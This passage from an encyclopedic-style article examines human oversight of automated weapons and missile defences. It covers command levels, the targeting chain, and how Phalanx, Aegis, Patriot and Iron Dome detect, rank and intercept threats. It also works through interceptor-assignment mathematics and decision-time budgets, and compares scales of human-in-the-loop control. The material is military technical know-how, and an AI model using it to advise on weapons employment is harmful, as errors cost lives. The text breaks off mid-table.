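# Human control of automated military targeting and defence systems: tactical and operational oversight

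## Levels of command and the steps of an engagement

Human control of automated military targeting and defence systems means that people decide what these systems may do, and watch or stop them while they operate. Some are defensive guns and missile batteries that detect an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft and shoot it down faster than a crew could react. Others are software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets, which people then attack by other means. People control both kinds from the operator's console and from the headquarters that sets the rules beforehand.

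The human decision to use a weapon can come hours before it fires, as with a warship's last defence against missiles. Many ships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes guns of this class as built for responses that exceed human reaction times. In automatic mode, the gun's computer selects a threat, opens fire and checks whether the threat has been destroyed, without anyone on board acting. But a person has to order the gun into that mode. If the captain did so in the morning, on entering dangerous water, and a missile arrived at four in the afternoon, then in one sense a person did decide to fire at it, but hours earlier and without knowing it would come.

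Captains have had reason to keep the Phalanx gun on manual. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The captain, Glenn Brindel, normally kept the Phalanx on manual because on automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Brindel said that the crew was switching the gun over when the first missile exploded. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* instead has the gun going into "standby mode" at about 21:08, roughly a minute before the lookout reported a missile. A Navy board of inquiry blamed Brindel for letting the ship's readiness against air attack decay, while Brindel, in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, blamed radars and electronics that had not worked as advertised. Neither account settles whether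 a gun on automatic would have saved the ship, but only seconds remained by the time anyone saw the missile, so the setting had to be chosen earlier in the day.

### Who sits at each level

Most large armed forces divide command into three levels. *Strategic* command turns a political aim into military objectives, *operational* command turns those objectives into concrete tasks, and *tactical* command directs the forces that carry out those tasks. These definitions come from *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), an infographic by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

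The strategic level sits in a defence ministry or in a theatre headquarters, which commands a whole region. In NATO, the chain begins above this level with the North Atlantic Council, where member states' representatives approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores, before planners select individual targets. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes this chain using doctrine, courses, exercises, and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

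At the operational level, a joint force commander directs land, sea and air forces together. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), this commander works within a "joint operations area", and tactical operations take place in smaller areas inside it. An air operations centre does much of the work of turning the commander's guidance into air missions. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, one day's tasking order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a centre normally has about five orders in hand at once: one being carried out, one or more being assessed, and the rest at various stages of planning.

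At the tactical level are the ship, the missile battery and the aircraft, with the people at their consoles.

The boundaries between the levels of command are loose. An older US Army course text, *Levels of War*, generally places the corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, and all smaller units at the tactical level, but a companion lesson, *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, says that no precise line exists. The term "operational control" can also cause confusion. NATO officers use it to mean a commander's authority to direct assigned units, which is a matter between headquarters and has no special connection with machines.

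### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to fire to the result. Western forces commonly divide the work around it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2022), lists an extra step, "exploit", before the assessment.

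In the US Air Force version, to *find* is to detect a possible target with sensors that commanders have already pointed at likely places. To *fix* it is to identify and locate it precisely enough to permit an attack. Operators then *track* it, continuously recording its movement, and if they lose it they may have to fix or even find it again.

Most of the deliberation happens in the *target* step, which can be the longest of the six. Staff choose a weapon and an effect, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how force may be used) and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain approval. The *engage* step is to confirm once more that the target is hostile, send the order and fire. The *assess* step is to find out whether the attack worked and whether to attack again.

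In a planned attack, the chain from "find" to "assess" comes late. Ekelhof places it in the fifth of the six phases of NATO's targeting process. By then, staffs have set objectives, studied the enemy's systems, checked the intelligence on each proposed target and matched weapons to targets, and the joint force commander has approved a list in order of priority. Targets that turn up too late for this process go through *dynamic* targeting, in which the same checks may have to be done in minutes. For planned missions, the air commander passes the authority to engage to the crews. For targets that emerge during the day, Air Force doctrine favours delegating it to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation.

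Detection and tracking were the first steps to be automated because they are mostly measurement and arithmetic. Air-defence computers kept tracks while officers still chose what to shoot at. Close-in defence then automated the rest of the chain, because its "target" step requires only a few tests that engineers and crews set beforehand. Ekelhof lists Phalanx, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome as systems able to perform every function from searching for a target to checking whether it was destroyed. In planned attack the order was different, and people continued to give approval. Software was first used to estimate the effect of a bomb or the damage around it, and then to help with intelligence, which Ekelhof estimates makes up about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

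### Automated, autonomous, defensive

"Automated" and "autonomous" overlap in ordinary use. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, call a function automated if it runs through a fixed sequence and autonomous if it selects among several programmed actions according to its sensor readings. Even a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense. They acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain and that the choice of word can be political, since "automated" suggests more human control. For most purposes, a better test is what people still have to do. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, a definition that Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, takes from US policy. A *decision-support system* proposes or ranks targets for people to approve but does not fire.

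Under a strict reading of that definition, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, however simple its program. Few officials describe it that way. Deveraux calls protection against incoming missiles a generally accepted necessity, which the US military treats as teamwork between people and machines. Ekelhof excludes self-defence from the analysis of targeting because it involves no elaborate planning before firing and is subject to fewer policy constraints.

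It makes sense to separate attacks on chosen targets from missile defence, because an attacker picks the time and can usually wait, while someone defending against a missile can do neither and is destroying something with nobody in it. But the same defences can also shoot at aircraft with people aboard, and Bode and Watts examine cases in which such defences brought down airliners and friendly military jets. The captain of the Stark was trying to avoid that mistake. People may accept a gun firing at missiles without accepting its use against everything else it can hit.

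Both kinds of system are several decades old. The US Navy brought Phalanx into service around 1980, and other navies fielded comparable guns during the same decade. A land version followed, for use against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and by 2021 Bode and Watts counted at least 89 militaries with air defences able to identify, track and intercept threats. Targeting software has a different origin. The United States expanded its fleet of unmanned aircraft during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Deveraux, it did so mainly to gather intelligence and relieve a limited number of troops. Analysts could not keep up with the volume of intelligence, and by 2018 Ekelhof found that autonomous technologies were arriving first in the intelligence branches for that reason. In the wars of the 2020s, such software, including the American system Maven, helped staffs choose targets.

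### Three duties in law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. *Distinction* requires them to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires them to take feasible steps to check the target and spare civilians, such as using a smaller weapon, changing the time of the attack or calling it off.

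In a planned attack, each duty has a place in the staff work. Planners test for distinction when they clear targets for the list. A commander weighs proportionality using a collateral damage estimate, which Ekelhof calls an estimation, not a certainty. Precautions come up in the choice of weapon and again when the unit plans its mission. "Excessive" has no numerical definition, so proportionality in particular requires judgement about the situation. An automatic defence leaves no time for that judgement once a missile is in the air. People must make it earlier, when they decide where to place the system and what it may fire on, or else rely on an operator to notice that something is wrong.

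### Tactical and operational oversight

In *tactical oversight*, the people operating a system approve, supervise or interrupt individual engagements. In *operational oversight*, commanders and their staffs decide in advance where, when, against what and under which limits systems may act, and they monitor and change those limits.

Tactical and operational oversight are named after levels of command, but they differ in the timing of the decision and the number of engagements it covers as well as in rank. A ship's captain is a tactical commander, but the captain's morning order to put the gun on automatic governs every engagement until someone reverses it, and in that respect it works as operational oversight. Conversely, under US Air Force doctrine, the authority to engage certain sensitive targets may lie above the joint force commander, so a very senior person decides on a single strike.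 Some decisions fall in between. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes an operator who switches on the Phalanx algorithm when faced with too many incoming missiles. The operator makes that decision seconds before the firing, but it covers a whole raid.

The timing of a decision affects what the person making it can know and how long they have to consider it. A commander who sets limits three days ahead can consult lawyers and maps and debate the options, but cannot know that an airliner will take off late and cross the area. An operator can see the height and speed of a particular track, but may have only ten seconds to assess it.

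Writers disagree about whether the decision to deploy a weapon matters more than control at the point of use. Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it, and that focusing on the last moments of a strike gives a false picture of how much people decide. An article in War on the Rocks likewise emphasises the judgement that authorises force before anyone deploys the weapon. Bode and Watts hold that control at the point of use is decisive, and that it requires an operator who understands the system and the situation and can question what the machine proposes. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Deveraux is concerned with whether a responsible person chose to use force at all, and an order given hours earlier may be enough for that. Bode and Watts ask whether anyone could tell, at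 the time of the strike, that the target was wrong, which an earlier order cannot ensure.

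## How an automated defence detects, ranks and intercepts threats

Whether an operator can notice that a target is wrong depends a good deal on how many seconds are left after the automated steps are finished. Most air defences follow the same steps from the first radar echo to the interception, using the same kinds of equipment. Bode and Watts list four: radars that search and track, a command module that processes their data and plots possible points of interception, launchers, and interceptors (missiles or shells). Armed forces keep exact performance figures secret, but the general method is public.

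### From echo to track

A search radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. A single echo gives the direction and distance of whatever reflected it, which may be a missile, a flock of birds or the top of a wave. The computer therefore checks whether several echoes fit the path of one moving object. If they do, it opens a *track*, a running record of the object's position, speed, heading and identity. It then predicts where the object should be next and corrects the prediction with each new echo.

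Designers have to decide how many echoes a system needs before it starts a track. Requiring more echoes produces fewer false tracks, but each extra echo takes time that a ship may not have. In some American ship defences, the software requires more evidence where there is a lot of clutter. A false track on a display wastes an operator's attention, and in a defence that can fire without an operator, it can also cause a missile launch.

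Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, has a radar that steers its beam electronically, so it can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. The U.S. Navy fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) gives its capacity as more than 100 targets. Computers also merge data from different sensors. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text for naval technicians, describes a Ship Self-Defense System that builds composite tracks from several radars, from receivers that detect an enemy's own transmissions, and from identification signals.

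Small drones are hard to pick out at this early stage because they return weak radar echoes and can fly as slowly as birds. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the US Navy's own communications staff, reports that machine learning now speeds up Aegis radar processing by filtering out background noise, which helps particularly against cheap drones. The article gives no figures, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

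### Working out what the track is

The best-known aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder or the wrong code will not reply either. Crews and computers therefore also check factors such as speed, height, heading and distance from the normal air routes. Bode and Watts describe systems that compare each track with approved engagement zones, which staffs draw up from the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft.

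Patriot, the US Army's main missile defence battery, has separate settings for identification and engagement. The crew can let the computer sort friend from foe and still keep the decision to fire. The person who approves the shot may then be relying on a label the software has attached to the track.

Phalanx has no IFF. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship from its present course, and whether its speed is within limits the operator can adjust. These tests cover only the object's motion, so they can't establish whose it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was acquiring targets automatically and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt. Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun for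 the same purpose, does use IFF to rule out friendly aircraft.

### Threat evaluation

Threat evaluation ranks tracks by how dangerous and how urgent they are. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) distinguishes two things a ranking can measure, an object's *capability* and its *intent*. Capability is the damage the object could do, which depends on its type, speed and weapons. Software has to infer intent from clues such as heading, height and speed. The intent of a missile diving at a ship is clear, but an aircraft's intent is harder to judge because a descending airliner and a bomber starting its attack can look alike on radar for some time.

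In one published research model, users can influence the threat ranking without adjusting any individual track. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) uses rules that, for example, rate a target as a high threat if it is close, fast, low and very lethal, and its apparent purpose is to strike. A distant, slow, high-flying reconnaissance aircraft is a low threat, and the software interpolates between the extremes. Users also enter a "conflict level", from 0 for peacetime to 1 for full-scale war, which affects the model's estimate of intent. The same radar picture can therefore produce different rankings if someone has changed that number, possibly well before the aircraft appeared.

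### Weapon-target assignment

The next step is to choose which interceptors to use against which threats. Operations researchers call this *weapon-target assignment*, and Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard mathematics. Each threat has a value, which in missile defence stands for the harm it would do if it got through. For each threat, the computer multiplies this value by the chance that every shot at it misses. It then adds up the results for all the threats and looks for the assignment with the lowest total:

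expected loss = v₁q₁ + v₂q₂ + … + vₙqₙ

Here v is the value of a threat and q is the probability that every interceptor fired at it misses. If each of x interceptors hits with probability p, independently of the others, then q = (1 − p)ˣ.

Take three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and two threats. One interceptor leaves a 0.3 chance that the threat gets through, two leave 0.09 and three leave 0.027. The best split depends on the values:

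| Interceptors at first / second threat | Expected loss, values 10 and 4 | Expected loss, values 20 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 4.27 | **1.54** |
| 2 / 1 | **2.10** | 2.10 |
| 1 / 2 | 3.36 | 6.09 |
| 0 / 3 | 10.11 | 20.03 |

If the two threats have values of 10 and 4, the computer sends two interceptors at the first and one at the second. If the values are 20 and 1, it sends all three at the first and lets the second through. It switches when the first value is about eleven times the second, because a third shot at the first threat reduces the loss by only 0.063 times that threat's value, while a first shot at the second threat reduces it by 0.7 times the second threat's value.

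Suppose the first missile is heading for an aircraft carrier and the second for a small supply vessel. If the values are 20 and 1, the supply vessel gets no protection. No operator has to make that decision during the attack, because it follows from two numbers that a person chose beforehand. An operator who sees only the recommended shots may not realise that a different pair of numbers would have protected both ships.

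Other choices made in advance can have as much effect. Norkin also considers a version that limits the chance that any one threat gets through. If a commander set that limit at 10 per cent in the example above, each threat would need two interceptors, so three would not be enough. Another version adds the cost of the interceptors to the expected loss, which matters a great deal against cheap drones. Against a threat of value 4, a first interceptor reduces the expected loss by 2.8 and a second by a further 0.84. If each interceptor costs 1 on the same scale, the computer fires once, leaving a 30 per cent chance that the threat gets through.

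If all the threats are identical, none takes priority, and Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that the best plan for a single salvo is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible. With 21 interceptors against ten threats, and a 0.8 chance that each interceptor hits its target, just under 4 per cent of the threats get through on average, compared with more than 17 per cent under random assignment. Crews firing without coordination might come closer to random assignment, which is one good reason to let a computer assign the targets even where people decide whether to fire.

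These calculations assume that one miss does not make another more likely. But two interceptors can miss for the same reason, such as the radar following a decoy, and then the second adds much less protection than calculated.

Assignments are also hard to calculate during the battle, because interceptors miss and new threats appear. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using large language models for this changing problem. In its formulation, the defence can send several interceptors to one target and ignore low-priority decoys, and the assignments are either fixed or revised at set intervals. A person can still choose the values beforehand, but letting the software revise them during the battle would remove much of the human control that this choice provides.

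### Firing, checking and firing again

The computer aims at the point where the threat will be when the interceptor arrives. Unlike a guided missile, a shell cannot correct its course in flight, so a close-in gun compensates by firing many shells. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing shells, and the system adjusts the gun's aim to bring the shells onto the target.

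The defence then has to check whether the shot worked. Radar can easily give a misleading result, because wreckage keeps moving and still returns an echo. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the American ship El Paso hit a target drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun treated it as a continuing threat and fired again. Some rounds hit the bridge of another ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

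A missile crew can fire two interceptors at once, or fire one, check the result, and fire the second only after a miss. If each has a 0.7 chance of a hit, both methods have a 0.91 chance of stopping the threat, but firing both at once always uses two interceptors, while firing one at a time uses 1.3 on average. Firing one at a time also gives a person a moment to reconsider before the second shot, but it works only if the threat is far enough away to leave time for that shot.

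### How different defences divide the work

Phalanx and Goalkeeper protect a single ship in the last few seconds before a missile would hit. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that can do everything from detection to interception by itself, although public descriptions of Goalkeeper are very similar. Goalkeeper's search radar handles up to 18 targets, and after destroying one, the gun moves to the next in order of priority. Goalkeeper reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from detecting a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound to destroying it, opening fire at 1,500 m and finishing at 300 m. The crew mainly chooses the mode and limits beforehand and watches for problems.

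In January 2024, the US Navy destroyer Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, who control much of Yemen. The missile had come within about a mile of the ship, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*.

*Aegis* covers a much wider area and can also protect other ships. In Watermolen's account, computers combine the sensor data into one track file, operators select a weapon, and the computer then calculates when to fire and where the interception will take place. The human part can still be very short. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), Jeremy Robertson, the captain of the destroyer Carney, described fighting off Houthi ballistic missiles. The crew took nine to 20 seconds to establish whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could reach it,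 and to make sure that nobody was out on deck. Robertson also told Stancy, in *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, that the crew were following pre-planned responses.

Patriot defends a site, such as an air base or a city, against aircraft and missiles. A typical battery has a radar, a control station, several launch stations and support vehicles (CSIS, *Patriot*). In semiautomatic mode, the computer classifies tracks, sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries and recommends a response, but an operator in the control station decides whether to engage (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In automatic mode, the computer does all of this itself. The US Army has stopped using automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, although the equipment still has it.

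Iron Dome mainly defends Israeli towns and bases against rockets. An unguided rocket follows a fairly predictable arc, so the computer can estimate where it will land from the first part of its flight. If it is heading for open ground, the defence can let it fall and save an interceptor. Somebody must first mark on a map what is worth protecting, and the system can then use that map to handle many rockets without a new human decision. There is little time for one, since a rocket that travels 10 km on a 45-degree arc is in the air for about 45 seconds, ignoring air resistance. According to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that discussed both Phalanx and Iron Dome, quoted by Bode and Watts, people at most accept or override the computer's plan within seconds.

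Defences against large numbers of cheap drones usually mix guns, missiles and jamming. Drones are slow, and the main problems are finding them, dealing with their numbers and not wasting expensive missiles. The Carney's crew found that some targets were predictable enough for the ship's five-inch gun, which helped conserve missiles. Robertson said that a ship does not have an "endless" magazine. The computer can assign the cheapest weapon that is likely to work, but the crew or their commanders have to decide how much risk to accept to save a missile for later.

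Governments are also trying to get such defences into service faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026 to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. The order is aimed at slow radio-frequency permits and safety reviews. These delays last for months and come long before an attack, so removing them does not give an operator more time during one.

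### The time budget

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which the missile comes into view is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 m above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 92 seconds later. At 900 m/s it takes 31 seconds.

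Only part of this time is available for a decision. Suppose the radar and computer need 10 seconds to form a firm track and identify the missile. If the interceptor averages 900 m/s and has to destroy the missile 9 km away, the ship must launch it 10 seconds before the missile reaches that distance. These are round figures for illustration, not those of a real ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
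|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to 9 km from the ship | 62 s | 21 s |
| Detection and identification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flight | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person | 42 s | about 1 s |

In 42 seconds, an operator can look at the track, ask a colleague and perhaps try to make radio contact in case the track is an aircraft, but one second is too short to do anything useful.

If the crew want time for a second shot after a miss, they have even less time to decide on the first. If they allow three seconds to check the result, they would have to make the first decision on the slower missile within about 25 seconds. They could not do this against the faster missile, because the first interceptor would have to leave the ship about 15 seconds before the missile came over the horizon. Against that missile, they can fire two interceptors together, or fire one with no time for another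 if it misses.

Close-in guns leave even less time for a person to approve firing. A missile entering a gun's 1.5 km range reaches the ship in 5 seconds at 300 m/s and in less than 2 seconds at 900 m/s. The gun also has to hit the missile well before it arrives, since pieces of a missile destroyed very close by can still strike the ship. Waiting for approval at this point would leave too little time to use the gun.

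Real margins can be longer or shorter. The military analyst Justin Bronk, cited by Bode and Watts, warns that advertised maximum ranges apply to large, sluggish aircraft at medium or high altitude, so a small missile flying low may have to come much closer before a defence can reach it. However, a radar in an aircraft at 3,000 m could have the same sea-skimming missile above its horizon from about 235 km, or 13 minutes away at 300 m/s. If the radar was powerful enough to detect the missile at that distance and could pass the track to the ship, the crew would have much longer to decide.

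Giving humans more time to decide can require more equipment. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) calculates this requirement for the orbiting interceptors that the United States wants for its planned Golden Dome defence. The paper analyses a proposed constellation of 2,000 satellites and assumes that an attacking missile burns its engines for three minutes. The defence needs about 30 seconds to detect the launch and another 15 to estimate a point of interception, and it must hit the missile at least five seconds before the engines stop.

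If the defence fires as soon as it can, the interceptor has 130 seconds to reach its target, and each satellite would have to weigh nearly 20 tonnes to cover its whole area. If people take 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor has 100 seconds and, with the acceleration that Wright assumes, cannot reach the edge of that area.

If the interceptor can hit the missile up to half a minute after its engines stop, there is time for a 30-second decision, but allowing that time raises the mass of each satellite from 2,620 kg to 10,900 kg. Against a slower missile that burns for five minutes, the same 30 seconds raises the mass only from 780 kg to 1,030 kg.

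However, even a fully automated defence might do better to wait, because firing early risks wasting one of the few interceptors in position on a missile that was no serious threat. In Wright's example, a defence that fires 45 seconds after launch has tracked the missile for only 15 seconds. The missile travels less than 10 km in height and distance during that time, so there is little information about what it is or where it is going. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km, and the first of its solid-fuel stages has burned out, which helps to show what type it is.

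### Too fast, too many, or enough time

A supersonic missile close to a ship is too fast for a person to approve the shot against it. More staff and better screens would not help, because neither one person nor a team can read, judge and act within a second. The practical choices are to let the machine fire, to detect the missile from further away, or to accept the hit. People can still control when the gun is on automatic and what it may shoot at.

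In other attacks, each threat is slow enough to handle alone, but there are too many of them. Suppose twelve missiles of the slower kind come over the horizon within one minute, one every five seconds. Each would leave 42 seconds for a decision if it came alone, but an operator who has to approve every engagement has only five seconds per missile to keep up. If the operator lets some wait, the average rises to only about eight seconds, because the last missile also has its own 42-second margin, and the operator has to keep up that pace without a break.

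Drones can create the same problem at much lower speeds. A small drone detected by radar at 5 km and flying at 50 m/s takes 100 seconds to arrive. One operator can easily deal with one drone in that time. If thirty appear together, the operator has just over three seconds for each, including identification and firing.

Commanders have more ways to handle many threats at once than to handle fast ones. They can divide the sky among several operators, who must then coordinate so that they don't fire at the same target or each leave it to another. They can also ask operators to check only the doubtful tracks, or to approve a whole group at once. Group approval saves time but checks each target less thoroughly, so an operator could approve an attack on a friendly aircraft mislabelled as a threat.

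The public record of heavy attacks on ships is limited. The Carney faced 19 threats on 19 October 2023, but that fight lasted for hours. In early 2024, Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* noted that American destroyers in the Red Sea had mostly shot down one or two targets at a time, and that it was unclear how crews and equipment would cope with larger coordinated salvos. The success of those crews is good evidence that trained people can work within nine to 20 seconds, but much weaker evidence that they could do so twelve times in a minute.

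In many other cases, the crew has enough time to decide. A ship's radar has a line of sight to an aircraft at 10,000 m from more than 400 km away. Even if the radar detects the aircraft only at 200 km, it takes about 13 minutes to reach the ship at a typical airliner's speed of 250 m/s. The crew can use that time to check the flight schedule, call the pilot and ask a higher headquarters, so speed is a poor reason for leaving the decision to a computer. A single drone or subsonic missile may also leave time for human approval, especially if another ship or aircraft has detected it early.

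The kind of target matters as well as the time available to respond. Most of the threats that leave the least time are missiles and rockets, while crewed aircraft often leave minutes. But both can arrive together. If a friendly jet returns to its carrier during a raid of twelve missiles, it appears as a thirteenth track on the same screen, and an operator who is giving each track five seconds has only that long to recognise the jet as friendly.

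## Degrees of human involvement

A person is "in the loop" if their approval is required before a weapon is fired. The term applies both to an operator with five seconds to approve a shot at an aircraft of uncertain identity and to a commander who takes three days to approve an attack on a bridge. It does not indicate how much time and information went into the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

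The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in an engagement, which officers often describe as OODA (observe, orient, decide and act). A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot engage a target without that person's approval. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon will engage unless that person stops it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody has to approve an engagement and nobody can stop it.

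If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a person in the loop does not fire, while a weapon with a person on the loop does. With everyone out of the loop, the weapon also fires, but the operator could not have prevented it.

Writers draw the last boundary in different places. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition that covers robots able to select targets and use force "without any human input or interaction". Read literally, that describes almost no weapons, because somebody has to activate and deploy them. Wood (2026) uses "off the loop" for systems that people can neither guide nor override after deployment, which is easier to apply. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, is wary of descriptions like "man out of the loop" because they overlook the decision to use the weapon, which is much the same objection as Deveraux's.

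A person's place in the loop can also change during a flight. For example, an operator might watch a drone over a radio link and be able to call off its attack. If the enemy jams the link and the drone is programmed to continue, the operator is out of the loop, although nobody has altered the drone or its orders.

### Why one label per weapon is too coarse

Many weapons have several modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a defence against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which fits more than one official American definition depending on its mode. Similarly, Patriot's operator is in the loop in semiautomatic mode and at most on the loop in automatic mode, although the radar and missiles are the same.

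The label may also change during an attack. A pilot who picks out a ship and fires a homing missile at it is in the loop at launch. But if the missile has no data link, nobody can recall it, and the pilot is out of the loop for the rest of its flight. Most people would still call this a human decision, since the pilot chose that ship.

Other systems have several points of human control. War on the Rocks describes a group of drones under one supervisor, who first orders them to search an area and destroy what they find. When the drones find something, the supervisor confirms what it is and then separately gives permission to fire. The drones rely more on their autonomous features when the enemy is jamming, so a supervisor might still choose the search area but no longer confirm targets or give permission to fire.

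Weapons also differ in which functions they automate. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person chooses its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but it does not move, navigate or fire without a person. Both are "partly autonomous", but that term does not specify which functions are automated.

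### Scales of ten and five levels

Engineers faced this problem long before the debate about autonomous weapons. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted research of this kind into five levels for weapons. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. The two scales correspond roughly as follows:

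| Sheridan and Verplank | What the computer does | Nearest level in Sharkey | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; a person decides and acts | 1: a person deliberates before starting any attack | In |
| 2 | Lists all the options | 2: a person chooses from a list of targets | In |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | 2 | In |
| 4 | Suggests one option | 3: a person must approve the program's target | In |
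| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | 3 | In |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time | 4: a person has limited time to veto | On |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | 5: the program attacks without human involvement | Out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | 5 | Out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its program calls for it | 5 | Out |
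| 10 | Acts and ignores people | 5 | Out |

The label "in the loop" is broad, covering half of the ten levels. The differences between levels 7 to 10 do not affect the first target, but they can affect later ones, because an operator who learns at once that a gun has fired at the wrong object may be able to stop it before it fires at another.

Sharkey uses the five levels to decide which kinds of control are acceptable. At level 1, the person knows the situation around the target at the time of the attack, can react if it has changed since planning, and can call the attack off. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person has enough time and attention to consider each target properly. A ranked list of targets is a particular problem because a hurried person may choose the one at the top.

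Sharkey rejects the other three levels. He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and stop looking for evidence against it. Level 4 leaves too little time for doubt, and the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. In Sharkey's view, this conflicts with the presumptions that protect civilians in international humanitarian law, which require an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. At level 5, the machine both selects the target and attacks it.

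The case against level 3 is weaker than the case against level 4. Sharkey accepts level 2 on condition that people have time to deliberate, but does not accept level 3 on the same condition. An analyst who spends two hours checking one proposed target against other sources has surely deliberated more than one who takes a minute to pick from a list of ten. Automation bias is a good reason to require time and independent information at level 3, but it is not clearly a reason to reject level 3 altogether.

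At level 4 of Sharkey's scale, the degree of human control depends largely on how long the person has to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt the scale with slight changes. At their fourth level, a human supervisor can override the program and abort the attack. They mention no time limit, so this level could include a supervisor with ten minutes, who can do much of what Sharkey asks for.

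Sharkey's guidelines also fit attacks on chosen targets better than missile defence. They would rule out using a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, even though the crew has no time for any higher level of human control and a presumption in favour of civilians does little good when the target is certainly a missile.

### Rating each function separately

Both scales give a whole system one number. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens instead rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed that designers choose each function's level by how it affects the performance of the people involved.

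The functions divide up as follows in some of the systems described so far, along with two kinds of weapon used for attack:

| System | Gathering information | Analysis | Decision | Action | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine, within limits the crew set | Machine | On, if someone is watching and has time to stop it; otherwise out |
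| Patriot, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine; an operator may be able to stop it | Machine | On |
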